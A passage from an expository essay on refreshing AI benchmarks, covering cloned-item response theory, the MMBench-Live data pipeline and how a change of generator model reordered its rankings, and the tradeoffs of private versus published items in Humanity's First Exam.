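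An estimated score cannot show whether an old model was contaminated. If the model memorised questions from the first version, the Rasch model overestimates its ability and predicts a high score on the second. Only testing the old model on the second version would reveal the drop in its score. A single ability value also cannot represent a model that is strong on charts and weak on diagrams, so the prediction will be wrong if the proportion of charts changes. The method for choosing which old models to re-test also assumes that the new questions are about as difficult as the previous ones. Shabtay and colleagues found similar difficulty across their versions, but this assumption would fail for a transformation designed to make items harder.

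### The theory of cloned items

Exam developers had to deal with item families long before language models. In *Computerized adaptive testing with item cloning*, Glas and van der Linden studied how "clones" of exam questions could enlarge a question pool and reduce the cost of writing it. In their statistical model, clones of the same question can differ in difficulty. Each family has its own distribution of difficulty, and each clone is a random draw from it.

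Geerlings, Glas and van der Linden (2011), in *Modeling Rule-Based Item Generation*, add rules that explain why some families are harder than others. They distinguish between *radicals*, which are features expected to determine difficulty, and *incidentals*, which should not affect it systematically. In a statistics question, the need to apply Bayes' rule is a radical, and the story around the calculation is an incidental. The difficulty of an item is then

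difficulty = sum of the effects of its radicals + a random difference between clones

They applied this model to picture analogies that 1,350 children had solved. The radicals included the number of shapes in a picture and the number of changes, such as rotations, that turned one picture into the next.

Random differences in difficulty between clones average out over many families, but the effect of a change in a radical does not. Suppose a model has an ability of 1 and a typical clone has a difficulty of 0, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between clones. The model's chance of success is 79% on a clone 0.3 easier than typical and 67% on one 0.3 harder. Over 100 families with one clone each, these random differences shift the expected score by about 0.6 percentage points from round to round. If the rewriting makes every item 0.3 harder, the expected score falls by about 6 percentage points,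 however many items the round contains.

If developers know a family's difficulty distribution well enough, they can in principle add new clones without testing them first. Geerlings and colleagues point out that an exam could generate its questions while someone takes it. This approach would suit templates, but a benchmark's developers must first find out which features do not affect difficulty for language models. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic made some of its questions harder, although the template's steps stayed the same. Quotation marks should not affect difficulty either, but they reduced Qwen3-8B's scores far more than Qwen3-4B's. If a feature affects models so differently, one difficulty value per item is not enough.

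Researchers also have few models with which to estimate these distributions, and many are closely related. Kelly and colleagues fitted an item response model to 84,864 graded answers, but these came from only 26 combinations of model and reasoning effort. Six runs of the same model provide much less information about how difficulty varies between models than six different models would.

### Keeping the mix of tasks steady

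Developers can also try to make each round resemble the last, so that less correction is needed. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (ICML 2026) do this in *MMBench-Live* for the multiple-choice image benchmark MMBench. They collect recent images because they consider rewritten items more likely to drift in meaning and become less comparable.

Their system first describes each MMBench task and samples the original items to find recurring visual patterns. Questions about spatial relations often use maps, for example, so the system looks for new maps. A model checks the first ten images from each search. If fewer than seven fit the task, it rewrites the search, up to three rounds. The developers also balance the number of items across tasks and keep the same number of answer options.

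Language models then write each question, its answer and a plan for checking it. Tools carry out the plan, for example by locating objects or reading text in the image. A separate language model receives only the tools' written results, and the item stays in the benchmark if that model reaches the same answer. One update produced about 5,900 items in one to two hours for about $30. People who checked samples found 96% of the answers correct.

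The new images were closer to the originals than those from a version of the system without the visual patterns and search feedback. However, even when the tasks match, the questions and their difficulty may differ. For example, the original spatial-relations task has 18 kinds of answer, such as north or east, while the updated one has 36.

The update ranked six models in a similar order to the original, with a rank correlation of 0.83. For individual tasks, the correlation was only 0.43. Liu and colleagues then replaced the GPT models that specified the tasks and collected the data with Qwen models, and the leader changed:

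| Tested model | GPT-based version | Qwen-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.10% | 79.97% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 83.04% | 80.81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.41% | 82.45% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 77.18% | 74.30% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 74.83% | 72.05% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 73.85% | 70.73% |

On the second version, five models lost 2 to 3 points, while Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2 and rose from third to first. If both versions have about 5,900 items, this difference is too large to be chance. Qwen3-VL helped build the second version, so the images or tasks it selected may have suited it. Both versions had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the original MMBench, so that figure did not reveal the change in leader.

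Such effects may depend on the benchmark. When Shabtay and colleagues swapped the roles of GPT-4o and Claude in writing and filtering LiveXiv's questions, the models' ranking did not change. Developers should still treat a change of rewriting model as a new version of the benchmark, and test several models on items from both the old and new rewriters before combining the results into one series.

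### Private items and public checks

The longer a benchmark's items stay secret, the longer developers can reuse them as anchors. *Humanity's First Exam* keeps 432 of its 544 items private and publishes the other 112. Each family of items is either entirely private or entirely published, but training on the published families may still help with the private ones.

Kelly and colleagues chose the public families by estimating how well each seed item separated strong models from weak ones, then taking the top fifth at each difficulty level in each category. The public set ranks models in nearly the same order as the full exam, with a correlation of 0.97. This makes it useful to outsiders, but publishing it exposes many of the most informative items to contamination. The correlation may fall if developers train on the public items.

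A growing gap between a model's public and private scores could indicate such training. But with only 28 public families, a family score near 80% has a standard error of more than 7 points, so this comparison would detect only large effects.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In the dispute over GSM-Symbolic, outsiders needed the published templates to discover that the numbers had become larger. When nearly every model fails a private item, nobody outside the team can check that item for mistakes.

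Dynamic benchmarks can reduce this conflict by publishing each round once a new one has replaced it. Outsiders can then look for mistakes and recalculate old scores, although they may find a mistake only after people have relied on the result. Since developers can train on published variants, the anchors should come from families that never appear in a published round. Independent reviewers could check those anchors under a confidentiality agreement.

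Maintainers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private items and gold answers before testing begins. When they release the files, anyone could confirm that nobody had changed them after seeing the results. Reviewers would still have to read the items to check that the gold answers were right.
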